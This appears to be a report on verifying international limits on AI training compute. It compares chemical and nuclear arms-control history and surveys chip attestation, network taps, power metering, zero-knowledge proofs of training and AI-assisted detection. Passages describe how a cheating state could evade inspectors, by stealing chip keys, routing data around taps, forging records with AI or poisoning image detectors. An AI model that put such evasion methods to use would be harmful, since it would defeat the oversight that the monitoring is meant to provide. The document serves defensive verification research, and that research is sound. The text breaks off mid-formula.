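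The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at short notice, at any site in another member state, and the accused government can't refuse. No member has demanded one in almost three decades. A government that does so risks revealing its intelligence sources, looking reckless if inspectors find nothing, and facing a demand in return. Short-notice inspections are among the measures that Rahman rated for finding hidden AI training. The chemical record suggests that an AI treaty should make some of them routine, so that an inspection doesn't require one government to accuse another.

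Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors then found traces of agents that Syria had not declared. Of the 26 problems they raised with its declaration, 19 were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. International investigators had also blamed that government for further attacks with sarin and with chlorine, which is too common in industry for inspectors to track. The new government let inspectors in, and they learned that more than 100 sites might be connected with the programme, many more than Assad had declared.

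Russia's case exposed a different gap. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared stock. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but declarations and inspections focus on listed chemicals, and Novichoks were not on the lists. Members agreed to add them in 2019.

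A compute threshold has a similar weakness, because a cheater can look for a dangerous capability just outside what it covers. But AI developers change their training methods every year, whereas chemists rarely invent a new class of nerve agent.

### Missiles and warheads

The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles covered what each side could count by satellite, and neither side had to admit inspectors. In 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

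By then, though, the United States and the Soviet Union were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside, just as a photograph of a data center doesn't show which chips it holds. Counting the actual warheads would have required on-site inspection, so negotiators first assumed that every missile of a given type carried the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with.

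Foreign inspections in the Soviet Union became possible when Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, reversed his country's long opposition to them. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for posting inspectors at a rival's chip factories.

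New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, with covers hiding the warheads' design. The two countries completed 328 inspections before pausing them in 2020 during the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending the required data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

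Nuclear arms control declined even though satellites did not get worse. In *No Losers*, Perkovich blames the decline on domestic politics that punish compromise, on new technologies, and on rivalries among more than two powers. Any agreement on AI would have to survive the same conditions.

### What made verification improve or decay

Governments often paid for better tools only after a failure or a scare. The table shows how long some of the fixes took and how far the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall in that time, at two of the rates discussed earlier.

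| Weakness | When it became clear | Repair | Delay | Fall in compute needed at 1.5× a year | At 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling explosions from earthquakes | 1959 | Better seismic methods, late 1960s | About 10 years | 58-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Undeclared nuclear sites | 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | 11-fold | 729-fold |
| Nerve agents outside the lists | 2018 | New listings in force, 2020 | 2 years | 2-fold | 9-fold |

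Even the quickest of these repairs would be slow for AI, and it only added names to a list.

Some progress also came without a prior failure. The spy satellites that the United States built to learn about Soviet forces later made treaties possible. From 1976, two decades before the nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature, an international group of seismologists tested methods that went into the treaty's monitoring network. The record is also biased, because historians can study only the violations that someone found.

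Access to sites has depended mostly on politics. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors because its leaders changed their minds, and Russia later refused them even though the inspection methods still worked. Seismologists met the American standard of 1963 within a few years, but governments didn't agree on a full test ban until 1996. Many of those governments wanted to keep testing, so doubts about verification can't have been the only obstacle.

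But instruments did influence what states were willing to limit. The 1963 treaty banned tests in places where each side could detect them from outside, and the 1972 agreement limited launchers that satellites could photograph. If AI follows that pattern, governments would most easily accept limits on very large data centers. Verifying limits on smaller sites, or on what the chips are doing, would require the kind of access that Russia withdrew.

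The test ban also shows how unreliable early estimates can be. In 1959, American officials had usable data from only a few explosions. In 1960 they proposed banning tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which they thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, that magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons, so monitoring there was eight times as sensitive as they believed. Estimates of the smallest data center that satellites can find also rely on very little evidence and could be just as wrong in either direction.

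### The material for a bomb does not shrink every year

The biggest difference between the two fields is that nuclear inspectors have a nearly fixed target. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough, a reduction of a third over half a century. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller but did not change how much enriched uranium a bomb needs.

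The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the power needed to enrich uranium by a factor of about 50, but it took decades. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by the same factor in less than four years. At 1.5-fold a year, that would take just under ten years.

Detection of nuclear tests is one of the great successes of verification technology, but it improved much more slowly than the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling. The smallest identifiable explosion went from 20 kilotons in 1959 to 0.5 in 2026, halving about every 13 years. Using the 2012 figure of 0.2 kilotons instead, it halved every 8 years, and about every 5 in closely monitored regions. The compute needed for a given capability halves in 20 months at the slower rate and in under 8 months at the faster one. A fixed limit on AI would stay enforceable for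 long only if methods for finding hidden chips improved several times as fast as seismology did.

AI inspectors have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. Chips fail and become outdated, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and far fewer countries can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. These advantages help more with tracking new chips than with finding hidden ones. Inspectors can seize uranium or dilute it until it is useless for weapons, but seizing a trained model achieves little if the government has already copied it.

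### What researchers disagree about in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in the newsletter Amodo, takes an optimistic view of this history, crediting verification technology with making nuclear coordination possible. It argues that similar tools would let the United States and China slow AI development without trusting each other, and reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools in July 2026. The history of arms control supports the weaker claim that tools make some agreements possible. Adequate tools for verifying a full test ban existed for decades, but governments did not take the opportunity.

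*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that an agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance, and sets out to measure how intensive verification is under different treaties. Any such measure has to separate the rights a treaty grants from the inspections that take place. Judged by its text alone, the Chemical Weapons Convention would score very highly for challenge inspections, although no member state has ever requested one.

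Daley doubts that better monitoring necessarily makes agreement easier, because better analysis also extracts more secrets from the data used to prove compliance. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the fear of spying worse. Something like this happened in 1963, when Moscow saw inspectors as spies and American critics treated decoupling as proof that no ban was safe. But the missile inspections that began in 1988 are a counterexample, because inspectors got much closer to secret weapons than anyone had proposed in 1963, and covers over the warheads were enough to protect their design.

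Other authors reject the comparison with arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that AI could greatly increase a state's power. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that also published their article, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, with states competing for chips, factories, talent and energy.

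The chemical convention weakens that objection, since chemistry is also a general-purpose technology and inspectors visit commercial plants every year. But such inspections can miss a lot, as Syria and Salisbury showed. The point about power is harder to answer. Daley accepts that some nuclear agreements depended on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting advantage, that country would have little reason to accept limits or even monitoring. Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their large training runs so that neither is taken by surprise.

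In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines which of 24 IAEA methods would transfer to AI, leaving aside whether AI needs its own version of the agency. Of the three methods she discusses in detail, a public database of news, research papers and shipping records about AI seems the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Voluntary reports by developers come next. She rates detailed inventories of the hardware in data centers as the least feasible, because they require an international body with the power to demand them. Most proposals for limiting compute depend on such inventories, so the methods that are easiest to copy would do little to enforce a limit on training.

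Authors who otherwise take different approaches worry about the pace of AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules. Daley admires the seismologists who tested monitoring methods before the test ban existed, but he thinks two decades is too long for AI. He proposes short, repeated rounds of testing in which companies, chip makers, intelligence agencies and independent scientists find out what each method can detect and what confidential information it exposes.

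In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, American and Chinese researchers draw on past cooperation between their countries and discuss how the two could develop verification methods that both would trust (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take more research and testing.

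## Security hardware that could show how chips are used

Data center inspectors would need a way to confirm what the chips have been doing without seeing the owner's models, code or customer data, much as covers kept New START inspectors from seeing warhead designs. Researchers have proposed several kinds of hardware for this. Parts of it exist as prototypes at the end of 2026, but none of it is ready for use against a government that wants to cheat.

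### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks on how a state uses large amounts of compute. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement on its own, and a cheater who faces several has to defeat them all.

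Governments could soon start using the layers that depend on people, because these need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Rahman's low rating for whistleblower programmes against governments suggests that these methods would work better against companies than against states.

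Shih and colleagues, the group of American and Chinese researchers, sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat the three as complementary, so they too would combine methods.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation relies on a private key that is stored inside the chip and should never leave it. The chip uses the key to sign a statement, for example about the code it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can then check which chip signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it. Nvidia's confidential computing already does a limited version of this. It runs a customer's work in a protected area of the chip and produces a signed report on the software running there.

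The same key could show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds, counting the trip in both directions, is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server about 3,800 kilometres away in Singapore, so its owner could not pass it off as being there.

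In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy asks for a system that can locate chips to within 100 to 500 kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. An early prototype exists, but it works only if nobody has tampered with the ordinary processor beside the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key from the chip in Shanghai could copy it to a device in Singapore, which would then answer on time.

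If a chip stops responding, the location check shows that it is missing but not where it went. Licensing would make missing chips less useful. Each chip would need a signed licence to run at full speed, so a diverted chip would slow down when its licence expired. Longview Philanthropy also wants to fund licensing prototypes.

The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would attach a secure processor to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Because the secure processor would sit on the chip's data path, it could check the chip's work against what the owner has declared. It could also enforce rules, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model.

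Companies and lawmakers are increasingly interested in such features, mostly for other reasons. The software company EQTY Lab has launched a product with Intel and Nvidia that creates signed records of AI training and inference, as reported in TelecomTalk's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and Nvidia Launch Verifiable Compute AI Framework*. The product is meant for companies that want to show they follow the rules. A rival government that relied on it would have to trust two American chipmakers. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require AI chips to have location verification to prevent smuggling. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Congress to pass it.

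Researchers with physical access to machines have broken some confidential-computing protections. A cloud customer may accept that risk, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own chips. Under a treaty, however, the chips' owner is the party that might cheat. A government could practise on spare chips in private until it had a reliable attack. If the attack let it steal a chip's signing key, it could sign false statements about the chip's use that would look the same as genuine ones.

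Inspectors would therefore have to guard the chips or watch them with cameras. Scher and Thiergart say an advantage of location checks inside the chip is that nobody has to visit the data center, but that advantage mostly disappears against a determined government. The checks would still be useful against smugglers, who have less time and fewer specialists.

The Verifier would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, researchers have shown how a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. The paper also reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

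### Devices that record traffic

That history is why the *System overview* design does not ask either side to trust the other's chips. It works as follows:

1. Glass splitters copy all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI chips and pass the copy to a recording device called a network tap.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the content but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Only the hashes leave the building.
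3. The owner keeps the original traffic and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching traffic to an isolated room in the data center.
5. In that room, separate computers trusted by the owner, the Verifier and a third party repeat the calculations. They release a verdict only if all of them agree.

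Both sides need to trust only simple parts such as the splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The fast machines that repeat the calculations never receive the owner's claimed result, so they can't copy it. Nuclear researchers built similar systems for inspecting warheads. One, CIVET, analysed a warhead's radiation with simple equipment that both sides could examine, and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed.

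Random sampling keeps inspections manageable. Suppose a country has 1 million H100s in known data centers and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden training run that it declares as ordinary work. If inspectors repeat 100 randomly chosen pieces of work, they have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one from the forbidden run. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same run would need only about 1,200 chips three years later, and 100 checks would have only an 11 percent chance of including part of it. But 2,500 checks would raise the chance to 95 percent, and inspectors could spread them over the 90 days of the run. Inspectors therefore need more checks as violations require fewer chips, but the checks remain possible, while the search for hidden buildings eventually becomes impossible.

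That calculation assumes that repeating a falsely declared piece of work always exposes it, and that the forbidden work passes through the taps. A cheater might try to move data around the taps by another physical route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that parts for shielding and sensors would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the monitored chips. These parts would make leaks too slow to be useful for training, though they would not stop every leak. The estimate comes from three weeks of reading, and nobody has yet built and attacked the full system.

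Much of the basic equipment already exists, since stock exchanges and telecom companies use network taps, but verifying a treaty would also require parts that don't exist. For instance, researchers have built a device that strips hidden messages out of network traffic, but it runs on a switch that an attacker could reprogram. Engineers at the firm Amodo Design are still testing whether passive splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links in AI data centers.

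Those links matter most for training. When a few hundred chips answer users' requests, the data crossing the boundary around them is mainly text, which a tap can record cheaply. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so inspectors would have to put the whole cluster inside one boundary or record random samples from its internal links. The design's author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Verifying inference alone would help enforce a limit on training, because chips fully occupied with confirmed inference have no time left to train.

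Readers of the draft raised two objections that its author has only partly answered. One is that repeated calculations have to match the originals exactly, but computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A commenter predicted that removing every such difference would force developers to rebuild much of their software and push serious work onto unmonitored chips. The author, who had reproduced the output of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly, replied that the standard inference programs already give repeatable results. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

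The other objection is that false alarms could hide cheating. The design relies on deterrence, since a government that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if inspectors catch it even once. But a mismatch could also come from a software bug or a faulty chip. If such harmless mismatches are common, inspectors may learn to ignore them, and a cheater could hide a violation among them. The draft proposes testing to find the usual causes of false alarms, but it leaves the procedure for investigating a suspicious mismatch to later work and to governments.

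### Power meters and repeated calculations

Repeating part of the declared work can show that the declaration was accurate, but the chips might also have done something that their owner did not declare. The third technical layer that Baker and colleagues describe checks for this with an account of how the chips spent their time:

unexplained chip time = total chip time − time needed for the confirmed work

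During a training run, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose one copy, use a small cluster that both sides trust to repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare the result with the saved one. They also estimate how long the whole run should have taken. Power meters and other sensors show how long the chips were busy, and any large difference between the two times needs an explanation.

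The estimate of how long the work should take is a weak point. If a government secretly developed software that did the declared work 5 percent faster than inspectors thought possible, it could spend about 5 percent of its chips' time on something else while the meters showed the expected activity. In a country with 1 million H100s, that would equal about 50,000 chips, more than enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike random sampling, this method has a margin of error that grows with the total number of chips. Researchers also need tests to detect code and data designed to pass when only part of the work is repeated.

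Power readings might also show what kind of work chips are doing. Training usually draws more power than inference, and its power use rises and falls together across thousands of chips. The Institute for Progress reports early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial if nobody tries to disguise them. It is unclear whether this would still work against someone who makes training look like inference, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult against a state.

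They prefer a physical restriction similar to Plan A's limit on the data that racks can send. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could keep fast links with one another but have only a slow connection to the outside. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but it is less effective against training methods that need little communication between groups.

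### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data used. In principle, a developer could use one to prove how much compute a training run took while keeping the model secret, but existing methods are far too slow. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that using them would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. One of the fastest systems takes more than 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a single text of about 2,000 tokens, and training involves millions of much larger steps.

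In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only small, randomly chosen parts of the training computation. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training plan, the data and the starting model. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a network tap records the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step and proves that selected numbers from it follow from the plan and match the hashes.

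The auditor needs only a small sample of the results. If 1 percent of the results in a step are false, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 misses them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. Each proof could also include a running total of the FLOP used so far. A developer who had promised to stay below a limit could not produce a valid proof after passing it.

So far, the measurements cover only part of the overhead. Making the calculations exactly repeatable requires slower software, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimated total overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model is about 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. That would be a large improvement on earlier methods, but nobody has tested it at that scale. When a model is divided among chips in one common way, current repeatable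 software reduces communication speed by 64 to 89 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each parameter. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters, and if such proofs turn out to be impractical, the researchers would have to redesign the whole method. The method also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each word, as many of the largest now do.

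The proofs also do not remove the need for inspectors. Without an independent record of the traffic, a developer could invent a complete and consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, while the chips did something else. The strongest version of the design therefore uses a network tap that the auditor owns and installs.

### How long the hardware would take

The published schedules depend heavily on whether engineers have to change the AI chips themselves.

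| Goal | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Design and test one version of FlexHEG for existing chips | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Working FlexHEGs from a dedicated organisation | 2–3 years | Longview Philanthropy |
| A mature FlexHEG prototype to hand over to industry | 3 years, at about $30 million | Institute for Progress |
| A deployable proof of concept for zero-knowledge proofs of training | About 3 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
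| New verification chips, from specification to installation | 6–10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

Most of these estimates describe what a well-funded project could do. The time allowed in the first, which Scher and Thiergart gave in November 2024, has already passed. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress finds that no verification technology is mature and that most of the promising ones have not become working prototypes. The estimate may still have been right, because no project of the necessary size seems to have started on time. A government that relies on these estimates should measure the time from when the work is funded.

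After the prototype, manufacturers still have to produce the devices in large numbers, and someone has to install them or wait until new chips replace the old ones. The next table adds up these stages, assuming work starts at the end of 2026. The design and testing times come from the estimates above, and the other durations are illustrative assumptions.

| Stage | Devices added to existing chips | Features built into new chips |
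|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Adoption and manufacture | 1 year | 2 years |
| Installation, or replacement of older chips | 1 year | 3 years |
| Total | 4 years (end of 2030) | 8 years (end of 2034) |
| Fall in compute needed for a capability at 1.5× a year | 5-fold | 26-fold |
| Fall at 3× a year | 81-fold | About 6,600-fold |

Like chips sold before tracking begins, the older chips would soon be a small share of the total, but their absolute number is more worrying. In this example, manufacturers would sell chips without the new features for another five years. By then, the world's stock would be nearly 100 times as large as today if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and about 40 times as large at 2.1-fold growth. An agreement that relied on new chips alone would start with an enormous number of chips that lacked the hardware to show how they were used.

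Added devices avoid most of this delay because they can also monitor chips already in data centers. The *System overview* draft aims for equipment that suppliers can deliver within weeks or months of a decision, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 percent, so it rules out new chip designs. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar combination of simple monitoring devices in data centers and one secure data center that both sides have checked. Features in new chips would still be worth developing because they could eventually give the most detailed evidence, but Huawei would have to build them into its chips too.

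Governments could make an agreement before this hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Inspections are more intrusive and only allow less precise rules, so a government that would accept sealed monitoring devices might still refuse inspections.

### Who pays for the research

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, by a measure the Institute for Progress calls optimistic. Philanthropy pays for some of the work. Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million in its funding round, giving priority to designs that could be in use within one to five years.

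Equipment alone could use up such a budget. A single rack of the newest AI chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. The Institute for Progress therefore proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would share test hardware among researchers, offer prizes for specific inventions and coordinate building a data center whose work outsiders can verify. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation would pay for work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

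One proposed contest would test the technology against cheating. Each team would receive a small cluster, make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it, and win money for breaking those agreements undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would address the biggest gap in the evidence, since most designs have been critiqued only on paper. But the teams could not match the capabilities of a real intelligence service, according to the proposal.

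Cryptography competitions that paid out more than $4 million in prizes made zero-knowledge methods 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category, and 150 times faster in one. Gains of that size would still leave the older methods of proving training thousands of times too expensive, so progress on proving training runs depends more on approaches that prove only samples of the work.

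Seismology is a more encouraging precedent because it improved quickly once governments paid for it. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to follow the example of Project Vela, the agency's programme for detecting nuclear tests.

A programme led by one government might struggle to persuade the other. The Institute for Progress accepts that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the results less, but thinks speed probably matters more. Shih and colleagues put more emphasis on research that both countries can trust. A quick American design would at least give Chinese engineers something to test for flaws, but fixing a flaw they found only after the hardware was installed could take years.

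The engineers also don't know exactly what to build. Amodo, which develops verification tools, says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims are most important to check. A device that confirms which model is answering users' requests may be useless for measuring a training run. More general devices could do either job, but they have to record more, which makes them harder to secure.

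### Which tasks the hardware helps with

Security hardware could help most with checking what known chips are doing. With good taps and sampling, inspectors could make more checks as compute needs fall, and they could tell permitted work from forbidden work in the same building. The hardware still would not show whether a permitted model is dangerous. MIRI notes that measuring the abilities of frontier models remains difficult, so an agreement that limits capabilities would also need better tests.

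Security hardware would help less with tracking new chips. Location checks could quickly show inspectors that a chip had left its registered site, and licences could make the chip less useful to whoever took it. Both work only on chips that have these features, and a government that diverted a chip could spend as long as it liked trying to remove them. Inspectors would still need accurate records from the factories.

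The hardware does almost nothing to find chips that are already missing. Nobody can attach a tap to an unknown data center, and an old chip without a location feature can't report its location. Better monitoring at known sites might even push a cheater towards hidden ones. The *System overview* design leaves out undeclared sites, and its author agrees with a commenter that they are a problem to solve first. The Institute for Progress assigns the job of finding them to intelligence agencies, which would use satellites, informants, intercepted communications and records from the chip supply chain.

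## AI as a tool for detection and for concealment

Inspectors have to search satellite images, customs data, company accounts and intelligence reports to find the chips that security hardware can't reveal. AI can review far more of this material than human analysts can. But a government that wants to hide chips can also use AI, for example to forge documents or run a secret project with fewer staff.

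### Where inspectors already use AI

Nuclear inspectors leave cameras running in plants between visits and later check the recordings. Their usual software flags any movement. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained image-recognition models to pick out the movement of spent-fuel casks from a reactor's storage pond to dry storage. In tests, the models were far more accurate than motion detection. The models flag events, and inspectors decide what the events mean. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it at one in Japan, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

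An AI tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre cut the number of video events that inspectors had to review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters. But inspectors no longer look closely at the other 689 events, so they would probably miss a theft that the tool mistook for routine work. Recordings of honest operators can't show how well the tool would work against an operator trying to fool it.

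Developers also have very few recordings of real cheating to train on. One way around this is to train a program only on normal activity and have it flag anything else. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has built such a program and passed it to the IAEA (Shoman 2024, *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*).

The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses AI software called NET-VISA to calculate which set of events would best explain the signals from seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound stations. The software also takes account of stations that recorded nothing, since a real event of a given size should have reached some of them.

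In early tests, NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer events than the older software. The gain in practice has been smaller, probably because analysts had already been finding most of what the older software missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) compared periods before and after analysts began using NET-VISA in January 2018. Their reviewed list of events grew by 4.6 percent, or about seven events a day.

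Automatic processing still misses many events. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, report that analysts add about 17 percent of the events in the final list through further searches, some guided by NET-VISA. Most of these events are below magnitude 4, and a government testing in secret would try to keep its explosions small.

### Searching for undeclared sites

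Cameras in a nuclear plant watch a known place. To find a hidden data center, AI would have to search a whole country.

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. AI can compare images of the same place taken at different times and mark what has changed, so analysts could concentrate on new buildings. Parada and colleagues warn that experts have labelled too few images for nuclear work, partly because there are few historical cases. Examples of data centers are easier to find, since developers have built many large ones in the open. But AI can't detect a difference that the image doesn't show, so it would help less with small data centers.

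Purchase records may be more useful for finding small sites. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping data. The comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records that pointed to chip smuggling did not need AI, but AI could make similar comparisons for every port, product and company. The IAEA is also developing machine learning to identify public documents relevant to its work, according to *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024).

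AI could also combine clues that mean little separately. Suppose a building uses an unusual amount of power, its owner has no obvious customers, and a supplier has delivered networking equipment there. If each clue is ten times as common at hidden data centers as elsewhere, and the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds that the building hides a data center by 1,000. But if only one building in a million does, the odds after all three clues are still about 1 in 1,000.

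### False alarms when violations are rare

That low starting point causes trouble even for accurate tools. Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency have built a program that distinguishes harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones with 96 percent accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Suppose inspectors had an equally accurate tool for screening purchases of electrical and computing equipment. They screen a million purchases a year, of which 20 supply a hidden project, and the tool is right 96 percent of the time about both innocent and guilty purchases:

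- It flags about 19 of the project's 20 purchases.
- It also flags 4 percent of the innocent purchases, or about 40,000.

Only about one flag in 2,100 is real. If an analyst needed an hour to check each of the 40,000 flags, the work would occupy more than 20 people for a year. A government could afford that, but it could not demand that a rival explain every flag.

More data can make the problem worse. If inspectors add another million purchases and none of them belong to the project, they get 80,000 false alarms in total and the same 19 real flags. A second test helps if it uses different evidence. On the original purchases, another test with 96 percent accuracy would leave about 1,600 false alarms and 18 real flags, and a third would leave 64 false alarms and almost as many real flags as before. But if the same forged invoice fools all three tests, the extra tests don't help catch that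 purchase.

Inspectors could also accept missing most of the project's purchases, because finding one may be enough to start an investigation. A stricter tool might catch only 5 of the 20 but wrongly flag only 1 innocent purchase in 10,000. Inspectors would then have about 105 flags to check, 5 of them real. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) lists accuracy and false alarms as problems for AI in both video surveillance and spent fuel checks.

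### How AI could help a cheater

A cheater could use AI to produce invoices, customs forms and staff records that agree with one another. Inspectors often catch false declarations by finding contradictions, so consistent forgeries would remove one of their best clues. Records held by foreign suppliers and banks would be harder to falsify.

Parada and colleagues warn that states could also forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate another country. Images have been altered before, as when a Swedish state agency edited trees and fields over a government organisation's headquarters in aerial photographs. A country with its own satellites can check for such changes, but an international body that buys images or receives them from governments is easier to deceive.

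Another approach is to mislead the software that analyses the images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats and cites research on patterns that disguise objects from aerial detectors and on tampering with the detectors' training data. A person might notice something odd in the same picture, but only if the software passed it on. Inspectors can reduce the risk by having people review a random sample of the images the software has cleared.

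A government could also use AI to test its plan for a hidden project against the methods inspectors are likely to use, and change the plan before building anything. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping their methods secret, but then the states under inspection would have less reason to trust the results.

Automation might help secrecy even more by reducing the number of people who know about a project. In the earlier example, a project with 500 staff had a 92 percent chance of at least one report a year. With 50 staff, the chance falls to 22 percent. A project would still need some people on site, because AI can replace programmers and researchers more easily than electricians.

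### A model of hiding and finding nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of whether new technology will help states hide nuclear weapons programmes faster than it helps others find them. They call it a conceptual framework rather than a forecast in its online version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*. Its central measure is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

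RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect, both on an invented scale. In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative value favours the detectors. Evasion then follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and levelling off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

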